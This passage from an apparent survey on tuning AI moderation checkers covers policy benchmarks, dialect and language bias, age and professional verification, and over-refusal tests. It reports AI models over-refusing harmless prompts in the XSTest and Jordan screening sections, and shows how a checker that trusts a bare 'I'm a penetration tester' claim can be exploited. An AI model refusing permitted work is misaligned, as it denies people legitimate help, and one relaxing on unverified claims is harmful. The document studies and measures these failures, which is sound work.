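Retraining a classifier for every profession takes time, so it would be convenient if an operator could write a new policy instead. A hospital could tell its checker to allow clinical photographs, while a children's site used the same checker to block them. *PolicyShiftBench*, the test that accompanies *PolicyShiftGuard*, measures how well checkers follow such policies for images. Its 28 policies combine seven kinds of risk with settings such as medical education, journalism and family platforms. The 2,000 test cases use only 265 images, nearly all of which are acceptable in some cases and violations in others.

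Three models listed facts about each image, such as whether it contained a real weapon or had a medical context. Fixed rules then converted the facts that most of the models agreed on into the answer counted as correct under each policy, so two answers for the same image can differ only because the policies differ. People who judged the cases without seeing these answers agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time, so some of the answers are probably wrong or debatable.

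The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses every pair of cases that have the same image and kind of risk but opposite correct verdicts. The score is the share of pairs in which the checker gets both verdicts right, calculated for each combination of image and risk and then averaged. A checker that ignores the policy always scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

| Checker | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
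|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL scored far below random guessing, which means they usually gave the same verdict under both policies. An operator looking only at F1 would have missed this failure, because GuardReasoner-VL's F1 was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's. General models followed the policy better, especially larger ones, but even Gemini 3 Flash got only about half of the pairs right.

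PolicyShiftGuard-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after further training, so the increase from 4.8% to 72.1% shows what retraining can do. The most important step used pairs of policies for the same image, one that blocks it and one that allows it. If s is the model's score for "violation," the training adds this penalty to the usual one:

penalty = max(0, m − (s under the blocking policy − s under the allowing policy))

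The penalty disappears once the first score exceeds the second by the margin m. Because the image is identical, the model can reduce the penalty only by using the policy. Without this penalty, training on the extra cases lowered the model's average F1 from 72.9% to 59.2%. With the penalty, F1 rose to 76.9%.

Retraining helped less with policies unlike those in the training data. PolicyShiftGuard-7B classified 86.3% of cases correctly under familiar types of policy and 69.9% under new ones. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no training for this test, reached 78.3% on the new ones. PolicyShiftGuard-7B still got more of the matched pairs right under the new policies (70.4%, compared with 55.9% for Gemini), so it was better at detecting policy changes but worse at classifying individual cases. An operator who expects to write unusual policies should therefore test a strong general model alongside the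 specialized one.

### Applying many rules at once

A real policy contains many rules, and a checker can apply one correctly and misapply another. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which the checker receives several policies together and must label each text under all of them. A text counts as correct only if every label is correct.

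| Model | Texts with every label correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

A checker that scores 46.3% can still be right most of the time on each individual policy. If each text came with ten policies and errors were independent, a checker would need to be right about 92.6% of the time on each policy to reach that score. With five policies, it would need about 85.7%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so nobody can convert the score into an error rate for a single policy. The score also doesn't separate false blocks from missed violations.

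OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-120b by training gpt-oss-120b further to apply written policies. With the same policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored almost 14 points higher than the original model, so even a checker designed to be adjusted by editing its written policy depends on earlier training. OpenAI says a dedicated classifier trained on many labelled examples may still be better for complex risks.

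Feng and colleagues tested longer policies. Their AdaptiveSafety test has 1,000 cases, half of them violations, and each comes with a policy of 1 to 100 rules. Most cases are records of an agent's actions. AdaGuard-8B was the largest checker they trained. Its overall verdict was correct in 89.5% of cases, and it identified exactly the rules the agent had broken in 77.1%. For policies with 51 to 100 rules, the figures were 88.4% and 77.2%, with no sign of a sharp decline. But the long policies came with different cases from the short ones, so adding rules to the same cases might give a different result.

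A checker that names the right rule helps an operator retune the policy by showing which sentence to rewrite. The agent had broken about 85% of the rules that AdaGuard-8B named, but AdaGuard-8B found only about 66% of the broken rules.

The next table compares this test with DynaBench, whose policies come from a different research team. The false block rates are calculated from the reported scores.

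| Checker | AdaptiveSafety: caught | AdaptiveSafety: false blocks | DynaBench: caught | DynaBench: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 82.2% | 3.2% | 74.9% | 21.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.0% | 44.8% | 68.9% | 9.1% |
| Jev | 88.2% | 23.4% | 71.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.8% | 41.6% | 74.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 26.2% | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each do much better on the test that their own developers built. On the other team's policies, AdaGuard's false block rate rises from 3.2% to 21.4%, and DynaGuard's rises from 9.1% to 44.8%. Both can apply a new policy, but they do so most reliably when the policy and the cases resemble their training data. The ranking of Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes also differed between benchmarks, so a published score is a poor substitute for testing a checker on the operator's own policy.

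Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B also received the policy, but it kept judging by its fixed categories of harm. Feng and colleagues built AdaGuard by retraining the Qwen3Guard models on 10,939 examples. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AdaptiveSafety from 58.9% to 89.5%. Retraining can therefore overcome a model's fixed categories of harm when a new prompt is not enough.

### Instructions or examples

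An operator can also retune a checker by putting past decisions in the prompt instead of more rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on posts from the social network Bluesky. Models received either up to about 3,000 words of policy, or short definitions with ten past decisions for each type of violation and ten acceptable posts. Two of the researchers labelled every test post, and a third settled their disagreements.

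The table shows results on 1,000 random posts. The "instructions" rows use the full policy. Only 2.7% of the posts broke the policy, so each violation caught or missed changes a catch rate by about four points.

| Checker | Guidance | Violations caught | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | – | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Instructions | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
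| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 67% | 53% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 | Instructions | 58% | 31% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 88% | 27% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 | Instructions | 67% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 92% | 31% | 0.47 |

Gemini 3.5 did equally well with either kind of guidance. For GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4, examples had much the same effect as a stricter threshold: both models caught many more violations and raised roughly twice as many false flags. GPT-5.6's F1 hardly changed, even though the checker's behaviour changed a lot.

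Bluesky's own system missed most violations but wrongly flagged none of these posts. Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the acceptable ones. Gemini has the higher F1 score, but a platform with millions of posts a day might not want to remove that many acceptable posts automatically. It could send flagged posts to reviewers instead.

Models flagged far too many posts when their instructions gave only a short definition of each violation. Adding detailed rules on what each definition covers and exempts roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Explaining the reasons behind the policy helped some models, but the detailed rules helped more consistently. A company adapting a checker for doctors or chemists should therefore put most of its effort into the exceptions. For example, if the rule is only "Block instructions for making poisons", it is unclear whether to allow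 a toxicologist's questions. Exempting dosage, detection and treatment would resolve many of these cases.

The choice of examples also mattered, and typical violations worked best. Choosing the violations most similar to the post under review made models flag too much, especially as rude, possibly because the examples didn't include the most similar acceptable posts. The model therefore saw many reasons to flag the post and few to pass it. Matched examples of violations and acceptable posts, like the policy pairs that PolicyShiftGuard trained on, might work better.

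Examples also make labelling slower and more expensive. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and about 10 with examples. For Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, labelling with examples cost about three times as much as with instructions. Much of the difference came from the images in the examples, so it should be smaller for a checker that reads only text.

Majumdar and colleagues also tested two specialized safety models against the general models they came from, again on the random posts.

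| Checker | Policy | Violations caught | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own categories | 42% | 9% | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 50% | 16% | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 | Bluesky's | 83% | 30% | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 96% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Mistral | Bluesky's | 88% | 22% | 0.35 |

Bluesky's policy cut Llama Guard's false flags from 15.3% to 4.5% on a separate set of safe posts from news organizations, universities and similar accounts. But Llama Guard still did much worse than Llama 4, which had no special safety training of this kind. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that their chemistry classifiers worked less well when they started from a model that already had safety training than when they started from one without it. This was probably because the safety-trained model had learned a broader idea of harm, such as treating any discussion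 of explosives as dangerous.

Shieldstral's result is more surprising because its developers trained it to accept different policies, yet it flagged 34% of the random posts, almost all wrongly. The label "policy-following" therefore describes how a developer trained a checker, and an operator still has to test whether the checker follows a particular policy.

Some disagreements come from the policy itself. When one model labeled a post rude and another labeled it safe, the first model's explanation often cited the definition of rudeness and the second's cited an exception. The two researchers who reviewed these cases agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. No checker can be reliably right about such posts until someone at the company decides which rule takes priority and writes that down.

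### How far each kind of checker can be retuned

| Checker | New policy text | Examples | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Someone must edit the list itself | Help to choose words | Not needed |
| Formal check | Needs a new translation, then hours of correction | Reveal mistakes in the translated rules | Not needed |
| Classifier that never sees the policy | No effect | Can only reset the threshold | Can change the boundary, using real or generated examples |
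| Safety model with fixed categories | Small to moderate effect | Not tested in the Bluesky study | Large effect with about 11,000 examples |
| Strong general model | Large effect, especially from detailed exceptions | Similar effect at a higher cost, sometimes with more false blocks | Usually unnecessary as a first step |
| Policy-following checker | Large effect on policies like those in its training, uneven on others | Not tested in the Bluesky study | Large effect, especially with matched pairs |

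For a new subject, an operator should usually start with a strong general model and a policy that spells out the exceptions. A specialist in the field can collect harmless requests and pair each with a similar one that the policy forbids. If the checker misjudges either request, the operator can clarify the rule and test it on pairs that weren't used to write it. Retraining becomes worthwhile when clarifying the rules stops helping, or when the general model is too slow or expensive for the traffic. By then, the operator already has the matched pairs needed for training.

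## Fitting the checker to different groups of users

Checkers sometimes wrongly block specialists because of what they ask about, and other people because of how they write. A checker's score can depend on the dialect or language of the text, or on whether it mentions a minority group, as well as on the content. An overall error rate doesn't show this problem either.

### How one threshold produces unequal errors

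Suppose a checker's scores for harmless text follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for group A and 0.5 for group B. A threshold of 2 blocks 2.3% of A's harmless text and 6.7% of B's. Raising B's threshold to 2.5 lowers B's rate to 2.3% as well, but it also lets through any of B's violations that score between 2 and 2.5.

| Group | Threshold | Harmless text blocked | Violations missed |
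|---|---|---|---|
| A, violations centred on 3 | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| B, violations centred on 3 | 2 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| B, violations centred on 3 | 2.5 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| B, violations centred on 3.5 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| B, violations centred on 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

In the last two rows, B's way of writing adds 0.5 to the score of every text, harmful or not. The checker separates B's violations from B's harmless text as well as it does A's, so a separate threshold for B gives both groups the same error rates.

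If B's harmless text scores higher than A's but B's violations score the same, the checker separates harmless text from violations less well for B, and no threshold can give B both of A's error rates. With the same costs and base rate for both groups, the cost rule puts B's threshold at about 2.35. The checker then blocks 3.2% of B's harmless text and misses 25.8% of B's violations, both worse than A's rates. Only a better checker could lower one of B's error rates without raising the other.

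### Dialect and identity terms

Researchers found this problem in older classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the early work. Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that a classifier can wrongly learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity if abusive training examples mention the group unusually often. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The labels were part of the cause, because people who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

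Newer checkers still have the problem. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested three text filters on prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into each of five other English dialects. One harmless prompt described a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. NSFW-T, an open-source filter with a threshold of 0.5, scored the standard version 0.07 and the African American English version 0.69.

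The first two columns of figures below are NSFW-T's measured rates. The last is an estimate of how many violations NSFW-T would catch if each dialect had its own threshold, set to block 15.6% of harmless prompts. It comes from applying the normal model in the example above to the measured rates.

| Dialect | Harmless prompts blocked | Violations caught | Estimated catch rate at 15.6% false blocks |
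|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 72% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 88.1% | 73% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 44% |

For African American English, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts seem to have risen together, so a higher threshold would remove nearly all of the difference. For Chicano English, raising the threshold enough to equalize false blocks would mean missing more than half of the violations. Not every dialect is penalized, since NSFW-T's false block rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell by 7.5 points for Jamaican English.

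OpenAI's Moderation API had the opposite problem, missing more harmful prompts when they were written in dialect. It blocked only 0.2% of the harmless standard English prompts, but its catch rate fell from 30.0% for standard English to 26.9% for African American English and 25.4% for Jamaican English. These drops are smaller than NSFW-T's changes, but they would not show up in an audit of false blocks alone.

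Unusual spelling alone doesn't explain the results. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by a language-processing model. Dialect still had a much larger effect than typos, by up to 28 points. One weakness of the study is that a machine wrote the dialect prompts. The researchers translated them back into standard English and confirmed that the meaning had survived, but this doesn't show that dialect speakers would write such prompts. Real users might trigger the filters more or less often.

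They also retrained NSFW-T's underlying model. Training it equally on all six varieties of English removed the penalty. Most of the benefit remained when dialect examples were scarce and the training program sampled them more often. Unlike a separate threshold, this remedy doesn't require the operator to work out which dialect a user speaks.

Identity terms cause errors in newer systems too. When Sabadin and colleagues tested the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, it flagged 52% of harmless English sentences in which people use a slur about their own group in a friendly or proud way. It also flagged about 65% of sentences that quote or mention hate to oppose it. Members of a targeted group are especially likely to need sentences like these.

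Replacing the checker may not be enough, because the model behind it can have the same bias. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of prompts in an entirely harmless set, including a sentence in which the writer called Judaism their heritage and identity. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filters disproportionately remove such texts from training data, where they make up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections.

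### Differences between languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, using sentences that native speakers wrote or checked. The hateful sentences contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless sentences resemble hateful ones, for example by mentioning a minority or denying a hateful claim. The table shows some results for Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode and for PolyGuard, another multilingual checker.

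| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both checkers missed far more hate in Hindi than in any other language. They also flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, so comparing only false blocks would make them look best for Hindi speakers. PolyGuard did poorly on both measures in Arabic, where it flagged the most harmless sentences and missed more hate than in any language except Hindi.

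Changing the threshold can't fix this. If you pick one hateful and one harmless Hindi sentence at random, Qwen3Guard-8B gives the hateful one the higher score 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure is 59% for Arabic and 84% for English. In Hindi, a stricter threshold would therefore block harmless sentences almost as fast as it caught hateful ones. Native speakers can tell the two kinds of sentence apart, with individual annotators averaging 92% accuracy across both kinds in Hindi and 86% in Arabic.

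Switching to a larger, more capable checker can widen the gap between groups, even though it is usually good advice. Going from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised Arabic only from 55% to 59% and left Hindi at 54%, while the average for the other nine languages rose from 65% to 81%.

Another system, a multilingual toxicity classifier, differed between languages mainly in the level of its scores. It gave a typical harmless sentence 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it flagged 42% of harmless sentences and missed 54% of hateful ones in French, while in Portuguese it flagged 58% and missed 25%. The single threshold was in effect loose for French speakers and strict for Portuguese speakers. Separate thresholds would even this out, but the classifier was close to guessing in both languages, so both groups would still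 get many errors.

The differences between languages are more informative than the rates themselves, which are all much higher than an operator would see on ordinary traffic because the sentences are deliberately hard. The guard models were also tested on a task they weren't built for, since they normally judge requests to a chatbot. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds similar systems, though they didn't test its products.

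### Why strict mode wins one multilingual test and loses another

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes a multilingual test in which strict mode, which blocks "controversial" texts, scores much higher than loose mode. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the report on a competing checker, includes one in which loose mode scores higher. Both tests use the same dataset, and the results agree when you compare the same part of it. The table gives the F1 scores that Lin and colleagues measured for the 8-billion-parameter version.

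| Part of the dataset | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 84.8 | 48.9 |
| Responses | 78.9 | 87.1 |

The Qwen team's own strict score on the prompts is 85.0, almost identical. The team didn't report results for the responses in this dataset.

de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, describe how they made the dataset. Most of the prompts are toxic comments from Reddit, which translators adapted for each of 28 languages. Some are openly toxic, while others are milder but led to a toxic continuation. For the responses, GPT-4 wrote toxic continuations and the translators wrote harmless ones. The dataset's public page, also titled *RTP-LX*, describes the toxic continuations as "much, much more toxic" than the prompts. Native speakers rated how toxic each text was, which is a different question from whether a chatbot could answer it safely.

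Strict mode does well on the prompts because many of them are mildly toxic and there is little harmless text to block by mistake. If nearly all of the prompts counted as harmful, the F1 scores mean that loose mode caught about a third of them and strict mode about three quarters.

The responses are either very toxic or deliberately harmless. Strict mode can't have caught fewer violations than loose mode, so its lower F1 must come from extra false flags. F1 can also be written as

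F1 = 2 × violations caught ÷ (texts flagged + all violations)

Extra flags therefore lower F1 only if the share that are right is less than half the current F1. The loose score was 87.1, so fewer than about 44% of the "controversial" responses can have counted as harmful. Many were probably harmless continuations of toxic prompts, which a checker can easily misjudge if it reads the prompt and continuation together. Lin and colleagues don't explain which toxicity ratings they counted as unsafe, and a different cutoff could change the size of the gap.

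The effect of the mode also depends on the language. In the Qwen team's results on prompts, strict mode scored 17 points higher than loose mode in English (92.1 versus 74.8) and 45 points higher in Arabic (88.4 versus 43.5). An operator who tested loose mode in English and then launched the chatbot in Arabic would get a much looser checker than expected.

That warning applies mainly to insults and veiled hostility. *SalamahBench* (2026) notes that many of the Arabic prompts in this dataset are conversational and only implicitly toxic, and that explicit requests for harmful help may be underrepresented. Lin and colleagues found only a 4-point difference between the modes in Arabic (85.9 and 81.9) on PolyGuard's prompts, which do include such requests. A community forum would therefore have more reason than a coding assistant to use strict mode in Arabic.

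Some differences between countries require a different policy, because adjusting a threshold can't account for them. De Wynter and colleagues asked native speakers to write prompts that could lead to an answer offensive in their own culture. One Thai example asks what role a monarch has in a country. Most checkers would pass this prompt, which is correct in most countries, but an operator in Thailand has to decide whether the topic needs its own rule.

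### Separate settings for minors

An operator who wants a stricter setting for minors must first find out which users are minors, which is harder than detecting a user's language from the text. The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. An identity document is harder to fake, but the operator then has to handle sensitive records, and some adults have no suitable document. Software can estimate age from a photo of the user's face, though people close to the cutoff are hard to classify. It can also infer age from how someone uses an account, but this requires analysing private conversations.

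In an invented example of misclassification, a service has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors. Its age estimate classifies 95% of the minors correctly and 5% of the adults as minors. The adult setting blocks 1% of adults' acceptable requests, and the stricter one blocks 8%.

| Arrangement | Adults' acceptable requests blocked | Minors on the adult setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adult setting for everyone | 1% | 100,000 |
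| Strict setting for everyone | 8% | 0 |
| Separate settings | 1.35% | 5,000 |

Separate settings look like a good compromise here, even with an imperfect age estimate. But 45,000 adults still get the strict setting, and they make up almost a third of the people on it. They could appeal by showing a document, but they would give up some privacy to get the service that other adults already have. The errors may also affect the same people repeatedly. If the software judges age from writing style, an operator should test it on different dialects, as they should the checker itself.

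A stricter threshold might also protect minors less than it appears to. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats." An unknown adult might send it while grooming a 13-year-old, and an older sibling might send it about a surprise present. No threshold can separate the two because the words are identical. Much grooming also consists of praise, small talk and questions about the child's day. To detect it, a checker needs information about who is speaking and what they said earlier, which requires more analysis of ordinary private conversations.

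Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test set, in any language, with such matched pairs for grooming, coercion or scams. The dialect and language studies described above don't break down their error rates by users' age. An operator can show without such tests that a minors' setting blocks more, but needs them to show that it blocks the right things.

### Verified access for professionals

Occupation can be even more useful to a checker than age, because it can distinguish two people who send the same request. Anthropic, for example, blocks some security work until it can better limit access to known professionals, and its Cyber Verification Program is meant for such users. A program like this works only if it admits honest professionals much more readily than people who pretend to be professionals:

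odds of misuse among verified users = odds among all users × (share of malicious users verified ÷ share of honest users verified)

Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, 5% of honest users are professionals who get verified, and every malicious user applies.

| Malicious applicants rejected | Share of verified users who are malicious |
|---|---|
| None (the checker believes any claim) | 2% |
| 90% | 0.2% |
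| 95% | 0.1%, the same as for all users |
| 99% | 0.02% |

A checker that relaxes whenever someone writes "I'm a penetration tester" would therefore relax for a group containing 20 times the usual share of malicious users. Even a verification process that rejects nine in ten malicious applicants would leave the group with twice the usual share. Many malicious users wouldn't apply, particularly if they had to give their real names, so a less selective process might be good enough. Verified users can still misuse their access, or someone can steal their accounts, and the damage may be greater because the checker blocks less.

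These programs also burden honest applicants, who have to reveal who they are and perhaps who employs them. This may exclude students and independent researchers. Approval takes time, so a security team that applies in the middle of an attack may get access too late. An operator or customer can judge a program by the share of honest applicants it rejects, the share of false applications it accepts, the typical wait, and how long it keeps the documents. None of the studies in this section measures these for Anthropic's program or any other, so its effect on either kind of error remains an open question.

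### Deciding whether to separate the groups

Separate settings for each group are easiest to justify when the operator already knows the user's group and the groups' scores differ mainly in level. Both are often true when users are grouped by language. The operator can apply a threshold for each language without any personal data beyond the text, and the French and Portuguese results show how far apart the scores can be.

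Dialect is much harder, because to apply a separate threshold the checker would have to infer each user's dialect, which is often close to inferring their race or ethnicity. It would sometimes guess wrong, and many people switch dialects between messages. Attackers could also imitate the dialect with the higher threshold. In the example at the start of this section, they'd gain nothing if the dialect raised every score by 0.5. But if it raised only the scores of harmless text, the checker would miss 30.9% of their harmful text instead of 15.9%. Retraining on a balanced mix of dialects avoids these problems, so it's the better remedy where the operator can retrain the checker or choose one whose developer has done so.

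Before doing either, the operator has to establish that the groups really differ, because small tests exaggerate differences. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per group, the best and worst groups differed by about 9 percentage points on average by chance, and with 400 cases by almost 5. It takes about 200 cases per group to reliably detect a group with a 20% error rate when the others have a 10% rate, and about 800 to detect one with a 15% rate. The operator needs that many harmless texts per group to compare false blocks, and the same number of violations to compare misses.

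If the difference is real, the operator can usually choose a fix by comparing the two error rates. A group with more false blocks and fewer misses than the others probably needs a higher threshold. A group with more of both, like the Arabic speakers in the PolyGuard test, needs a better checker. Until one exists, the operator can have native speakers review a sample of the texts the checker passed, as well as those it flagged.

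## Testing a checker before and after release

An operator can test a checker by counting both kinds of error on labelled cases, whether for all users together or for separate groups. The operator should follow the steps in a fixed order, because it is tempting to relax a limit after seeing the results.

1. Write down the tolerated error rates, such as the airline's minimum catch rate of 98% and maximum false block rate of 3%.
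2. Collect violations, along with harmless cases that resemble them. Real conversations are the best source. Where violations are scarce, people can alter harmless cases until they break the policy.
3. Run every case through the model alone, then through the model with the checker.
4. Choose the threshold using one part of the cases, and measure the error rates on another part that nobody has used yet.
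5. Release the checker and keep reviewing samples of live traffic.

The third step separates the checker's effect from the model's. In the test of PL-Guard, the model alone gave usable harmful guidance in response to 44 of 200 unsafe prompts, so no checker could have prevented more than 44 harmful answers.

The fourth step matters because the best result on a test is partly luck. Suppose an operator tests ten wordings of a policy on 100 harmless cases. Each wording wrongly blocks 10% of harmless cases in the long run, and their errors are independent. On average, the best-scoring wording will block just under 6% of the test cases, but about 10% of a fresh set.

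Over-refusal and harmful compliance need to be measured separately, because one can't safely be inferred from the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation (−0.03) between them across 21 open models. One of the models, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. But *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new test prompts automatically, found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The relationship seems to depend on the models and prompts.

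### XSTest and its paired prompts

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words that also have a dangerous meaning, such as "coke" for the drink. Others use figures of speech, harmless targets, video games, definitions or historical events.

Small edits then turned the safe prompts into 200 unsafe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person." There are fewer unsafe prompts than safe ones because, in four of the ten types, one unsafe prompt is the contrast for two safe ones.

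A checker that looks only for the word "kill," such as a word list, gets one prompt in the pair wrong. The airline could write similar pairs for its refund policy. If the policy excludes missed flights, one pair could be "You will get a refund because staff denied you boarding" and "You will get a refund because you missed your flight."

In 2023, XSTest found that Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the test's safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. The model fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed something violent in a safe context, such as a game.

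Röttger and colleagues warn that although failing the test reveals a weakness, passing it doesn't prove much. Every prompt is a single short question in English, with no earlier conversation. Some are also unlikely to come up in practice, such as a request for James Bond's social security number.

### Newer tests of over-refusal

XSTest barely distinguishes between current models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on several public tests in August 2026. This was a preliminary screening for a study of persuasion, and it shows which tests still distinguish between models. It also separates refusals that the model wrote from requests that the provider's classifier stopped. Of the six models, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had many requests stopped by a classifier.

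| Test | Prompts | Refusals written by the six models | Opus 5: stopped by classifier | Opus 5: refused by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (safe part) | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3–1.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 13.0% | 15.7% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 313 | 80.8–97.8% | 16.3% | 80.8% |

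A good score on XSTest is now weak evidence that a checker is good, because only six prompts separate the best model from the worst. XSTest is still useful for catching a badly adjusted checker. For example, PL-Guard made an older model refuse 14.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject contain harder harmless prompts and still show large differences between models.

The classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, and retraining the model to refuse less would not remove those blocks. The classifier also stopped about the same share of these harmless prompts as of StrongREJECT's harmful ones. It may still do better than chance on the topics it targets, if it covers only certain topics and leaves the rest to the model. An operator should log each layer's decisions separately to see which layer caused a refusal.

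Scores on the older tests may also fail to predict results on new prompts. In *SSP-Bench*, models' OR-Bench scores correlated fairly well with their scores on newly generated over-refusal prompts (rank correlation 0.60). For XSTest the correlation was −0.16, which is not distinguishable from zero.

But harder tests have less certain labels. *DDOR* (2026), which presents a rival way to generate such prompts, reports that OR-Bench's filter wrongly kept 28% of harmful prompts as "safe." That is 28% of the harmful candidates, not of the finished test. If a tenth of the candidates were harmful, about 3% of the finished test would be. When a good checker blocks only a few percent of the prompts, though, mislabelled ones could account for much of its apparent error rate, so people should read the prompts it blocks.

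Specialists need their own tests. *RefusalBench* (2026) has 141 prompts about biological research, plus a control set of 15 that a model should refuse. The control set helps distinguish a model that judges biology well from one that answers everything, but 15 prompts are too few to measure a catch rate precisely.

### The grader can change the result

A grader has to decide whether each response is a refusal, a harmful answer or neither. Chatterji and colleagues graded the same XSTest responses twice, once with a language model, Qwen3.5, and once by searching for phrases typical of refusals.

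| Setup | Over-refusal: model grader | Over-refusal: text patterns | Unsafe compliance: model grader | Unsafe compliance: text patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 2.0% | 14.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Model judge, then revision | 5.2% | 15.2% | 6.0% | 38.5% |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 34.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

With the policy in the prompt, the model refused 83 safe prompts according to the model grader and 247 according to the text patterns, which count caveats and hedged answers as refusals. The four setups rank in the same order for over-refusal under both graders, but an operator with a 20% limit would accept PL-Guard under one and reject it under the other. The choice of grader matters even more for the model judge, which prevented almost three quarters of the unsafe answers according to the model grader and hardly any according to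 the text patterns.

Text patterns can count too many refusals or too few. Over the whole screening, Jordan found that they put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when two model graders had to agree. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. Röttger and colleagues give the example of an answer about a dead pet that began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster," which a pattern can mistake for a refusal. For Opus 5, whose refusals are more conversational, the patterns found 7.0% and the graders 11.5%.

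*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends using text patterns to count over-refusals because a safety classifier can't count them. A refusal contains nothing unsafe, so the classifier will correctly label it "safe." That is a good reason not to use a safety classifier, but it doesn't show that text patterns are better than a model instructed to identify refusals.

Model graders differ widely too, especially about harmful answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models label the same 900 responses to jailbreak prompts under the same instructions. The share they labelled as harmful compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama-3.1-8B labelled no responses as harmful compliance, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 179.

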